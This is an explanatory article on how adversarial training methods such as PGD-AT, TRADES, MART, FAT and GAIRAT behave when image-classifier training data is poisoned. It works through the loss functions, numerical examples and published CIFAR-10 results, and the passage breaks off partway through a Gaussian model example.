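# How Adversarial Training Methods Hold Up When the Training Data Is Poisoned

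## Adversarial training and data poisoning: the background

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its prediction. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a classifier will be trained on. Both are relevant when someone uses adversarial training on data they did not collect or check themselves. Published results conflict on whether adversarial training then counteracts the poisoning or is undermined by it.

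Most of this work concerns image classifiers. These are neural networks with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that take an image $x$ and give each possible label a probability. Standard training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the trained network labels correctly.

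An attacker can alter the images a network is given at test time or the images it is trained on. At test time, the attacker changes an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that the trained network mislabels it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A poisoner acts earlier, by altering the training images. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), the poisoner does not know the victim's architecture, starting parameters or training routine. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds the restriction that whoever alters the data can do so only once, before training begins.

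### Adversarial risk and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training owes its usual mathematical form to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Standard training minimises the average loss over the data. They placed an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

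For each image $x$ with label $y$, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation $\delta$ can cause. A perturbation is allowed if $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, is at most $\epsilon$. The adversarial risk is the average of these worst-case losses, and the outer minimum is the smallest value of this risk over all choices of parameters. When $\epsilon = 0$, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary average loss.

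If a network kept the loss low at the true inner maximum for an image, no permitted perturbation of that image could fool it. For a deep network, though, nobody has a practical way to compute that maximum exactly. Training therefore relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), which works on one image as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the limit $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which changing that value raises the loss.
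3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

One round, with $\Pi$ for the projection, is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

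On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of two pixel levels each and limited the total change to any pixel value to eight levels. After each attack, the network takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The next time the same images come up, PGD perturbs them afresh against the updated network. This method is called PGD-AT when the loss is cross-entropy. TRADES and MART also alternate attacks and training steps but change the loss.

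Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, partly justifies the alternation. It implies that the gradient computed at the inner maximum gives a direction for lowering the adversarial risk. But its assumptions fail for real networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

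### The 8/255 limit and three separate budgets

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of eight levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Because the limit applies to each value separately, an attacker may shift every value in the image by up to eight levels.

Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work, treat changes of this size as imperceptible. This is a little generous, since Fowl and colleagues, working with larger photographs, call changes half that size "almost imperceptible". The figure is best treated as a convention that makes papers comparable.

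The same number turns up in three different roles, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from running them together.

| Quantity | Who sets it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Poison budget | The poisoner | The change to a stored training image, made before training |
| Training budget | The defender | The perturbation that PGD adds afresh during adversarial training |
| Test-time perturbation limit | Whoever attacks or evaluates the finished model | The change to a test image when measuring robust accuracy |

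Standard training has a training budget of zero. Many papers on adversarial training set all three quantities to 8/255 by convention, but the three need not be equal. A defender chooses the training budget without knowing the poison budget. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) vary the training budget while holding the poison budget fixed.

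### Why AutoAttack is stricter than PGD-20

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when a specified attack alters them within a set limit. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the result is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD (PGD-20).

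PGD can also fail in ways that more steps do not fix. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute these failures to the fixed step size, to which the results are sensitive, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A defender can accidentally cause this by multiplying all the network's raw scores by a large constant. The predictions stay the same, but PGD makes the network look more robust than it is.

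Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same procedure on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling cannot affect;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients at all.

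An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the test to 49 published models without a random component and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points, and one CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

For plain adversarial training, the correction is much smaller. Tao and colleagues trained a network with PGD-AT on clean CIFAR-10 and measured 50.63% accuracy under PGD-20 and 46.99% under AutoAttack. A gap of three or four points between two papers may therefore reflect only the choice of test. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. It is used to score entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).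 Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a stronger attack could still lower the figures.

### Kinds of poison

Poisoning methods differ first in their goal. Availability poisoning, which some papers call a delusive attack, aims to lower accuracy on all test inputs. Others use the term unlearnable examples, usually when the data's owner does the poisoning, for instance to stop a company from training a face recogniser on scraped photographs. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unlearnable examples from other poisoning mainly by intent, which is protection rather than sabotage.

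A stability attack, a term introduced by Tao and colleagues, aims to lower robust accuracy. It makes sense only against adversarial training, because a network from standard training has almost no robust accuracy anyway. In their experiments, a network given standard training on clean data still scored 0% under PGD-20. Targeted poisoning aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen test inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. A victim who checks natural accuracy on trustworthy test images will probably notice a successful availability poison but can miss the other three kinds of attack.

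Most backdoor attacks also mislabel the images they plant, as Tao and colleagues note. The availability and stability poisons discussed here change only the pixels, so a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog". Someone checking the labels by hand would find nothing wrong.

Poisoning attacks also differ in how much of the training data they alter. Early availability attacks worked on simple models such as support vector machines and often altered only a small part of the training set. Newer attacks on deep networks mostly alter every image, which assumes that the poisoner has access to the whole training set. Fowl and colleagues have in mind a social media company, which could perturb every user photograph before publishing it. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment but does not want competitors to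 build a good model from it. They also defend the assumption as a worst case for analysis. It fits poorly with an outsider who can add only a few files to a web scrape.

### Two recipes for perturbing the training data

Written out in full, the availability poisoner's problem has one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\max_{\|p_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta_p, x, y)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_p \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + p_i, y_i).$$

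Here $p_i$ is the fixed change to training image $i$, and $\theta_p$ is the parameters of the victim's trained model. For a stability attack, the adversarial risk replaces the average loss on the left. Solving this directly would require tracing the effect of every pixel change through the victim's entire training run, which is infeasible for neural networks. Poisoners instead choose each perturbation by its effect on the loss of a reference model, also called a crafting model.

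An error-maximising perturbation raises the reference model's loss on the correct label. Fowl and colleagues train the reference model on clean data, freeze it, and run 250 steps of PGD on every training image. The poisoned image is an adversarial example against the reference model, but it keeps its original label. In a variant, the poisoner pushes every image of one class towards the same wrong class.

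Suppose the perturbation makes the reference model classify a picture of a dog as a cat by adding non-robust features of cats, which are patterns that predict the label "cat" but that a small perturbation can reverse. A victim model trained on the picture learns to associate those patterns with the label "dog", and later labels clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabeling each poisoned image with the class the reference model assigned to it. Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, which is hard to explain unless the perturbations carry information about the wrong class.

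An error-minimising perturbation instead lowers the loss on the correct label. It is computed using PGD with the sign of the step reversed. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the method as a privacy tool, alternate between training the reference model for a few steps and updating the perturbations, and stop once the model's error rate falls below a threshold. They argue that the victim's network has almost nothing left to learn from a perturbed image because its loss is already near zero. They compute either a separate perturbation for each image or one for each class. Separate perturbations at 8/255 on all of CIFAR-10 reduced the natural accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, from 94.77% to 19.93%.

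The two groups disagree about whether error-maximising poisons work. Huang and colleagues generated them image by image, with 20 steps of PGD, and found that the network learned normally. The number of steps may explain part of the disagreement, because Fowl and colleagues' poison grew stronger with more steps. But even their 50-step version reduced accuracy to 16.53%, so step count alone seems a weak explanation. Fowl and colleagues also report that some of their poisons were much weaker than others, depending on the random starting point.

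Both recipes can be mistaken for adversarial training, since all three train the network on perturbed images. But adversarial training keeps recomputing each perturbation against the current network, which pushes the network to give the right answer everywhere within the limit around each image. A poisoned image carries one fixed perturbation, and standard training only has to fit that one point.

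### What poison does to standard training

When Fowl and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255, the natural accuracy of a ResNet-18 under standard training fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes. Halving the perturbation limit to 4/255 still cut accuracy to 40.14%.

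The result dates from 2021 and assumes a poisoner who controls the whole training set. The 6.25% figure also comes from one of the better poisons that Fowl and colleagues generated. Their more stable variant, which pushes each class towards a fixed wrong class, reached 7.25%. The victim would notice little wrong during training, because the network fitted the poisoned images with 99.99% accuracy. When tested on the clean originals of those images, it classified 6.16% of them correctly.

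## The training objectives and their loss functions

Four later methods modify PGD-AT. TRADES and MART change the loss, FAT changes when the attack stops, and GAIRAT changes how much weight each image gets.

In the formulas, $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes for an image $x$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the entry for the label $y$. The set $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains the images within the training budget $\epsilon$ of $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the image the inner attack finds in it. All logarithms are natural.

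The symbol $x$ always means the training image as stored, including any poison. A loss term that uses $x$ directly therefore exposes the network to the poison exactly as the poisoner designed it, while a term that uses $\tilde{x}$ adds the defender's perturbation to the stored image.

### PGD-AT: cross-entropy on the attacked image

PGD-AT, the method of Mądry and colleagues, approximately minimises the adversarial risk. With cross-entropy written out, the loss and the inner attack are

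$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i\mid \tilde{x}_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i \approx \arg\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x_i)} -\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x').$$

The loss has a single term, a cross-entropy that uses the label. The attack also uses the label, because it raises the same cross-entropy that the training step then lowers. The network trains only on the perturbed image, and the stored image $x_i$ is used only to set the centre of the permitted region.

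The main parameter is the training budget $\epsilon$. A larger budget is harder to fit because the network must make the same prediction over a larger region. The number of PGD steps, $K$, sets how thoroughly the attack searches that region.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.40, the loss is the same whether one wrong class has 0.45 and the model misclassifies the example, or two wrong classes have 0.30 each and the model classifies it correctly.

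### How TRADES splits the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, criticized PGD-AT for a different reason. Its loss is an upper bound on the robust error, the share of images that a perfect attacker could make the network mislabel. But the bound may be loose, and the loss gives the defender no direct way to trade mistakes on ordinary images against mistakes under attack. Their method, TRADES, starts by separating these two kinds of mistakes.

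The derivation uses a binary classifier with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The network outputs a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted label, so the prediction is correct when $f(x)y>0$. The decision boundary is the set of points where $f(x)=0$.

An image $x$ adds to the robust error if some $x'$ in $B_\epsilon(x)$ has $f(x')y\le 0$. This can happen in two ways. The network may mislabel $x$ with no perturbation at all, which is a natural error. Or it may label $x$ correctly but change its answer somewhere within the budget, which means that $x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues call this a boundary error. Every robust error is one or the other and never both, so

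$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" uses a toy problem to show that a classifier with lower natural error can have higher robust error. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every time the input increases by $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows every flip has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within $\epsilon$ of a flip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no perturbation can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

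Nobody can train a network by counting errors directly. The count stays flat under most small changes to the parameters, and minimising it is computationally intractable in general. Zhang, Xing and colleagues therefore replace each part of the split with a smooth quantity that is at least as large. They use a surrogate loss $\phi$, such as the hinge loss $\max(1-a,0)$, which penalises a small or negative margin $a$. The argument then takes three steps:

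1. An existing theorem on surrogate losses bounds the natural error. If $R_\phi(f)$ is the average of $\phi(f(X)Y)$, and a star marks the lowest achievable value, then $R_{\text{nat}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi)$. The increasing function $\psi$ depends on the choice of surrogate, and for the hinge loss it is simply $\psi(a)=a$.
2. An image can add to the boundary error only if some $x'$ within the budget gets a score of the opposite sign, or zero, so that $f(x)f(x')\le 0$. At such a point $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1 for any positive $\lambda$. The average of its worst-case value is therefore at least as large as the boundary error.
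3. Adding the two bounds gives

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'\in B_\epsilon(X)}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big).$$

The last term does not use the label, because checking whether a perturbation changes the network's answer only requires comparing its outputs with and without the perturbation.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues also prove that no better bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 3s, the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007. But that is a very easy problem, and the method they use in practice departs from the theorem. It drops $\psi^{-1}$, uses $\lambda$ to account for its effect, and extends the loss to many classes by analogy. Although the split is exact, the loss built on it is a well-motivated heuristic, and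 the theorem gives no guarantee for a ten-class image network.

### The TRADES loss and its label-free attack

Later papers usually write the many-class loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. With it, TRADES becomes

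$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the standard training loss, computed on the stored image and its label. The second term compares the predictions on the stored and perturbed images and does not use the label, so a defender can also compute it on unlabelled images.

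The inner attack also ignores the label. It looks for the $\tilde{x}$ that maximises the KL divergence from the prediction on $x$, even if that prediction is wrong. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x$, so PGD has no direction to follow from there. Zhang, Xing and colleagues therefore add a little Gaussian noise before the first step. On CIFAR-10, they then take ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031.

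The main parameter, $\beta$, corresponds to $1/\lambda$ in the bound and sets how heavily the loss penalizes a changed prediction. In the toy problem, a very small $\beta$ leads to the classifier that follows every flip, and a very large one leads to the classifier that always answers "positive". On CIFAR-10, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered natural accuracy by nearly ten points. Zhang, Xing and colleagues used values of 1 and 6 for their main comparisons.

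The first term of the TRADES loss is an obvious concern when the training data is poisoned, because it trains the model directly on the stored image at every step. PGD-AT trains only on perturbed versions of the image. The second term of TRADES may offset this, since it penalises reliance on any pattern that a perturbation within the budget can remove.

### MART: more weight on images the network gets wrong

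Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, point out that an image can have an adversarial example only if the network classified it correctly to begin with. During training, though, the network gets many images wrong before any attack, and PGD-AT handles these in the same way as the rest. MART, published in 2020, treats them differently:

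$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathrm{BCE}\big(p_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),y_i\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big)\,\big(1-p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

BCE here stands for boosted cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p_\theta(\tilde{x}),y\big) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x}) - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_\theta(k\mid\tilde{x})\Big).$$

This loss adds a second term to the PGD-AT loss. The term grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class, so the network lowers the loss by widening the gap between that class and the correct one. The inner attack is the same as in PGD-AT, using PGD to increase the ordinary cross-entropy with the label.

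The KL term also appears in TRADES, but MART multiplies it by one minus the network's confidence in the correct label on the stored image. The factor is 0.05 when that confidence is 0.95 and 0.80 when it is 0.20, so the same change in prediction adds sixteen times as much to the loss in the second case. The factor varies smoothly with confidence, with no sharp cutoff between correctly and incorrectly classified images.

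The label and the stored image both enter the confidence factor. The label also enters the boosted cross-entropy, and the stored image also enters the KL term. MART is closer to PGD-AT than to TRADES in having no separate standard-training term. But the network can still lower the second term by becoming more confident about the stored image, which gives a poisoned $x$ some direct influence on training. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms, and at $\beta=0$ only the boosted cross-entropy on the attacked image remains.

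### One image under the three losses

Take an image whose correct label is the first of three classes. On the stored image the network gives the probabilities $(0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$, so it answers correctly. After the inner attack it gives $(0.40, 0.45, 0.15)$, and the second class wins. This is a boundary error. TRADES and MART both need the KL divergence between the two lists:

$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.40}+0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.45}+0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.15}\approx 0.392-0.162-0.041=0.189.$$

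With $\beta=6$ for TRADES and $\beta=5$ for MART, the losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PGD-AT:}\quad & -\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92\\
\text{TRADES:}\quad & -\ln 0.70 + 6\times 0.189 \approx 0.357+1.134 \approx 1.49\\
\text{MART:}\quad & -\ln 0.40-\ln(1-0.45)+5\times 0.189\times(1-0.70) \approx 0.916+0.598+0.283 \approx 1.80
\end{aligned}$$

The sizes of the three losses don't show which method trains this network best, because the losses sum different terms and the user chooses the weights on those terms. With $\beta=1$ instead of 6, the TRADES loss for the same predictions is 0.55, below the PGD-AT loss, though the network is unchanged. A training curve that settles at 0.9 under one objective and 1.5 under another therefore doesn't show which model is more robust.

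What one can compare is how each loss responds when the predictions change. The table adds two variations on the example.

| Probabilities on the stored image | Probabilities after perturbation | PGD-AT | TRADES ($\beta=6$) | MART ($\beta=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.92 | 1.49 | 1.80 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.92 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.51 |

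In the second row, the network resists the attack because the correct class now has the highest probability, at 0.40 against 0.30 for each of the other two. The PGD-AT loss stays the same because the correct class's probability has not changed. The MART loss falls because the highest probability among the wrong classes is lower. The TRADES loss rises slightly, even though the answer is now right, because the new probabilities are a little further from the prediction on the stored image.

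In the third row, the network is worse because it now also mislabels the stored image, giving it the same prediction as the perturbed one. The PGD-AT loss again does not change, but the TRADES loss drops from 1.49 to 0.92 because the two predictions are identical. In terms of the error split, a boundary error has become a natural error, and the robust error is unchanged. For these probabilities, this change lowers the TRADES loss when $\beta$ is above about 3 and raises it when $\beta$ is smaller, which shows why a high $\beta$ tends to reduce natural accuracy.

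For simplicity, the comparison applies all three losses to the same perturbed image. In practice, the TRADES attack maximises a different quantity from the attack used in PGD-AT and MART, so it will often produce a different image.

TRADES does not have a single agreed formula. Zhang, Xing and colleagues write the second term as a general many-class loss between the two outputs, and use cross-entropy in their experiments section. Taken literally, that gives 6.30 for the example instead of 1.49. The cross-entropy between two lists of probabilities equals their KL divergence plus the entropy of the first list, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. Here the entropy is 0.80, and six times that accounts for the gap. The entropy of the output on the stored image does not depend on the perturbation, so the inner attack looks for the same perturbation under both versions. The training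 step differs because the cross-entropy version also pushes the network to be more confident on the stored image.

The order of the two predictions in the KL divergence also varies. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed prediction first, which gives 1.57. Zhang, Xing and colleagues explicitly allow either order. The value of 1.49 follows the version in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which also restates the MART loss used for the figure of 1.80.

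### FAT: stopping the attack early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed friendly adversarial training (FAT) in the same paper. They were concerned that PGD keeps raising the loss after the network already misclassifies the image. The perturbed image can end up deep among the images of another class, and the network then has to separate classes that the attack has mixed together. They call this cross-over mixture and blame it for much of the natural accuracy that PGD-AT loses.

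To illustrate the problem, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes, birds and deer, and plotted the outputs of one of its inner layers in two dimensions. The classes were separate for unperturbed images. They overlapped heavily after 20 steps of PGD, but stayed mostly apart when PGD stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. The plots make the explanation plausible, but a two-dimensional plot of one layer cannot establish that mixing causes the loss of accuracy.

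FAT keeps the outer loss of PGD-AT and changes the choice of $\tilde{x}$. Among the perturbed images that the network misclassifies by a clear margin, it uses the one with the lowest loss:

$$\tilde{x}_i=\arg\min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \ell(x',y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(x',y_i)-\min_{k}\ell(x',k)\ge\rho,$$

where $\ell(x',k)=-\log p_\theta(k\mid x')$ and $\rho$ is the required margin. If no permitted perturbation fools the network, FAT uses the one with the highest loss, as PGD-AT does.

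Solving this exactly would be expensive, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues approximate it with a version of PGD that has a stopping rule:

1. Start from the stored image and check the network's prediction.
2. While the prediction is correct, take ordinary PGD steps.
3. Once the prediction is wrong, take $\tau$ more steps and stop.
4. Stop after $K$ steps in any case.

The training step then lowers the cross-entropy between the label and the model's prediction on the resulting image, as in PGD-AT. The label also determines when the attack stops. The loss has no term that compares this prediction with the one on the stored image.

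In the numerical example, the second class leads the first by 0.45 to 0.40, a margin of 0.12 in the loss. With $\tau=0$, FAT would stop here and train on the image at a cross-entropy of 0.92. PGD-AT would take its remaining steps, and if those lowered the correct label's probability to 0.10, the network would train on an image with a loss of 2.30.

Setting the main parameter, $\tau$, equal to $K$ removes the early stop and makes the method equivalent to PGD-AT. In experiments with $K=10$, natural accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ rose, while robust accuracy improved at first and levelled off beyond about $\tau=2$. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\tau$ from 0 to 3.

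Stopping early also saves computation, because each PGD step requires a backward pass through the network. The saving shrinks during training because the attack needs more steps to cause a misclassification as the network becomes more robust. The training images therefore get harder without a preset schedule.

FAT also tolerates larger training budgets. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD-AT largely failed once the budget exceeded about 0.06 (15/255), while FAT with $\tau=3$ continued to work until about 0.09 (23/255). This difference matters to a defender who wants a training budget well above the usual 8/255 in case the poison budget is large.

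The stopping rule is a drawback when the data may contain poison, because it can leave stored images unchanged. If the network already misclassifies a stored image and $\tau=0$, the attack stops before its first step, and FAT trains on that image exactly as standard training would. This happens most at the start of training, when the network gets most images wrong.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also support FAT with a theorem. It bounds the robust error by the natural loss plus a modified adversarial loss, which takes the lowest loss (plus $\rho$) where the network is fooled and the highest loss where it is not. This bound is tighter than one that always uses the highest loss. But FAT minimises only the adversarial part and leaves out the natural loss, so the theorem, like the one for TRADES, motivates the method without exactly matching what it minimises.

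### GAIRAT: weighting images by how easily PGD fools the network

Several of the same researchers then proposed a second variant, GAIRAT, in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). It addresses robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images.

The paper's explanation begins with limited network capacity. A ResNet-18 can fit all of CIFAR-10 under standard training, but even larger networks hardly reached zero error on adversarial training images within 100 passes through the data. Keeping the prediction stable across a region around each image takes far more capacity than fitting the image alone. As training continues, more images become "guarded", meaning PGD can no longer find a perturbation that fools the network. If every image counts equally, the guarded majority outweighs the "attackable" images near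 the decision boundary, which the network can still learn from.

GAIRAT therefore gives each image a weight $\omega$:

$$\min_\theta\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega(x_i,y_i)\,\big(-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid\tilde{x}_i)\big),\qquad \omega\ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega(x_i,y_i)=1.$$

The inner attack is the full PGD of PGD-AT, except that it also counts $\kappa$, the number of steps needed before the network's answer becomes wrong. This count stands in for the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which nobody can measure directly in a deep network. An image that the network misclassifies from the start has $\kappa=0$. One that survives the whole attack has $\kappa=K$. The weight, before rescaling within each batch, is

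$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

The function decreases smoothly as $\kappa$ grows, and the main parameter $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the TRADES bound) sets where the drop occurs. With the usual $K=10$, the weight is one half at $\kappa=5+\lambda$. For $\lambda=-1$, a value used in some of the experiments, an image misclassified after three attack steps gets a weight of 0.88, and one misclassified after five gets 0.12. An image still classified correctly after all ten steps gets about 0.000006 and contributes almost nothing to training. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, all the weights become equal and GAIRAT reduces to PGD-AT.

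Early in training, $\kappa$ carries little information because the decision boundary is still shifting. GAIRAT therefore starts with a burn-in period in which every weight is 1, which lasted for the first 30 of the 100 passes through the data in the main experiments.

The cross-entropy and the step count $\kappa$ both depend on the label. The stored image affects the loss only as the starting point for the attack and the step count, but this still gives a poisoner some influence over the image's weight, at least in principle. A perturbation that makes the image easier to classify should raise $\kappa$ and lower the weight, and one that makes the network misclassify the stored image should raise the weight to its maximum.

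MART also treats images unequally, but it weights the KL term by the network's confidence on the stored image, whereas GAIRAT weights the adversarial cross-entropy by the step count. The GAIRAT paper argues that the size of the adversarial loss would be a poor substitute for the step count. Adversarial training reduces large adversarial losses, so they become less useful for telling important images from unimportant ones.

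GAIRAT's PGD scores are weak evidence of greater robustness in general. Under PGD-20, a wide residual network trained with GAIRAT reached 57.81% robust accuracy, against 51.96% for PGD-AT. But GAIRAT uses PGD both to build its training images and to set their weights, so a PGD test favours it. Under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses a different loss, robust accuracy fell to around 40% for ResNet-18 models trained with either method. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that the method does not perform equally well against all attacks.

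### FAT and GAIRAT as add-ons

FAT and GAIRAT can each modify another objective. Zhang, Xu and colleagues combine early stopping with TRADES and with MART, and the GAIRAT paper adds its weights to FAT, TRADES and MART. To interpret a result for "FAT", readers therefore need to know which loss was used, because FAT on top of TRADES may include a standard-training term that plain FAT lacks. In the published equation for FAT with TRADES, the label term is computed on the stored image, but in the pseudocode it is computed on the perturbed one, which would raise the loss in the three-class example from 1.49 to 2.05.

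Both add-ons were originally evaluated against PGD-AT and TRADES as baselines. MART, FAT and GAIRAT have since become reference points too. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) presents all three as established ways of treating training images unequally.

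## What robustness costs in natural accuracy on clean data

Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy even when the training data is not poisoned. Tao and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached 94.23% natural accuracy with standard training and 82.17% with PGD-AT. The standard network had no robust accuracy, while the PGD-AT network kept 46.99% under AutoAttack.

Damage from poisoning has to be measured against baselines like these. Over three PGD-AT runs, the standard deviation was 0.71 points for natural accuracy and 0.62 for robust accuracy, so a change of less than a point in either accuracy after poisoning may just be variation between runs.

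### A Gaussian model with one strong feature and many weak ones

Tao and colleagues use a small statistical model to show why an accurate classifier can be fragile. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input consists of $d+1$ independent numbers, called features:

$$x_1\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\sigma^2).$$

The first feature is strong because its average is one unit above or below zero, depending on the label. Each of the others averages only $\eta$ in the direction of the label and is almost useless alone, but thousands of them together predict the label very well.

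The natural classifier outputs the sign of $x_1+\eta(x_2+\dots+x_{d+1})$, and no other classifier is more accurate on unperturbed inputs. The robust classifier leaves out the weak features $x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}$ and outputs the sign of $x_1$.

Take $\eta=0.01$, $\sigma=1/3$ and $d=3/\eta^2=30{,}000$, and let the attacker move every feature by at most $2\eta=0.02$. The accuracies follow from the average and spread of each classifier's score, multiplied by the label so that a positive value means a correct answer:

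1. On unperturbed inputs, the natural classifier's score averages $1+30{,}000\times 0.01^2=4$, with a standard deviation of $\tfrac13\sqrt{1+3}=\tfrac23$. The average is six standard deviations above zero, so the classifier makes about one mistake in a billion.
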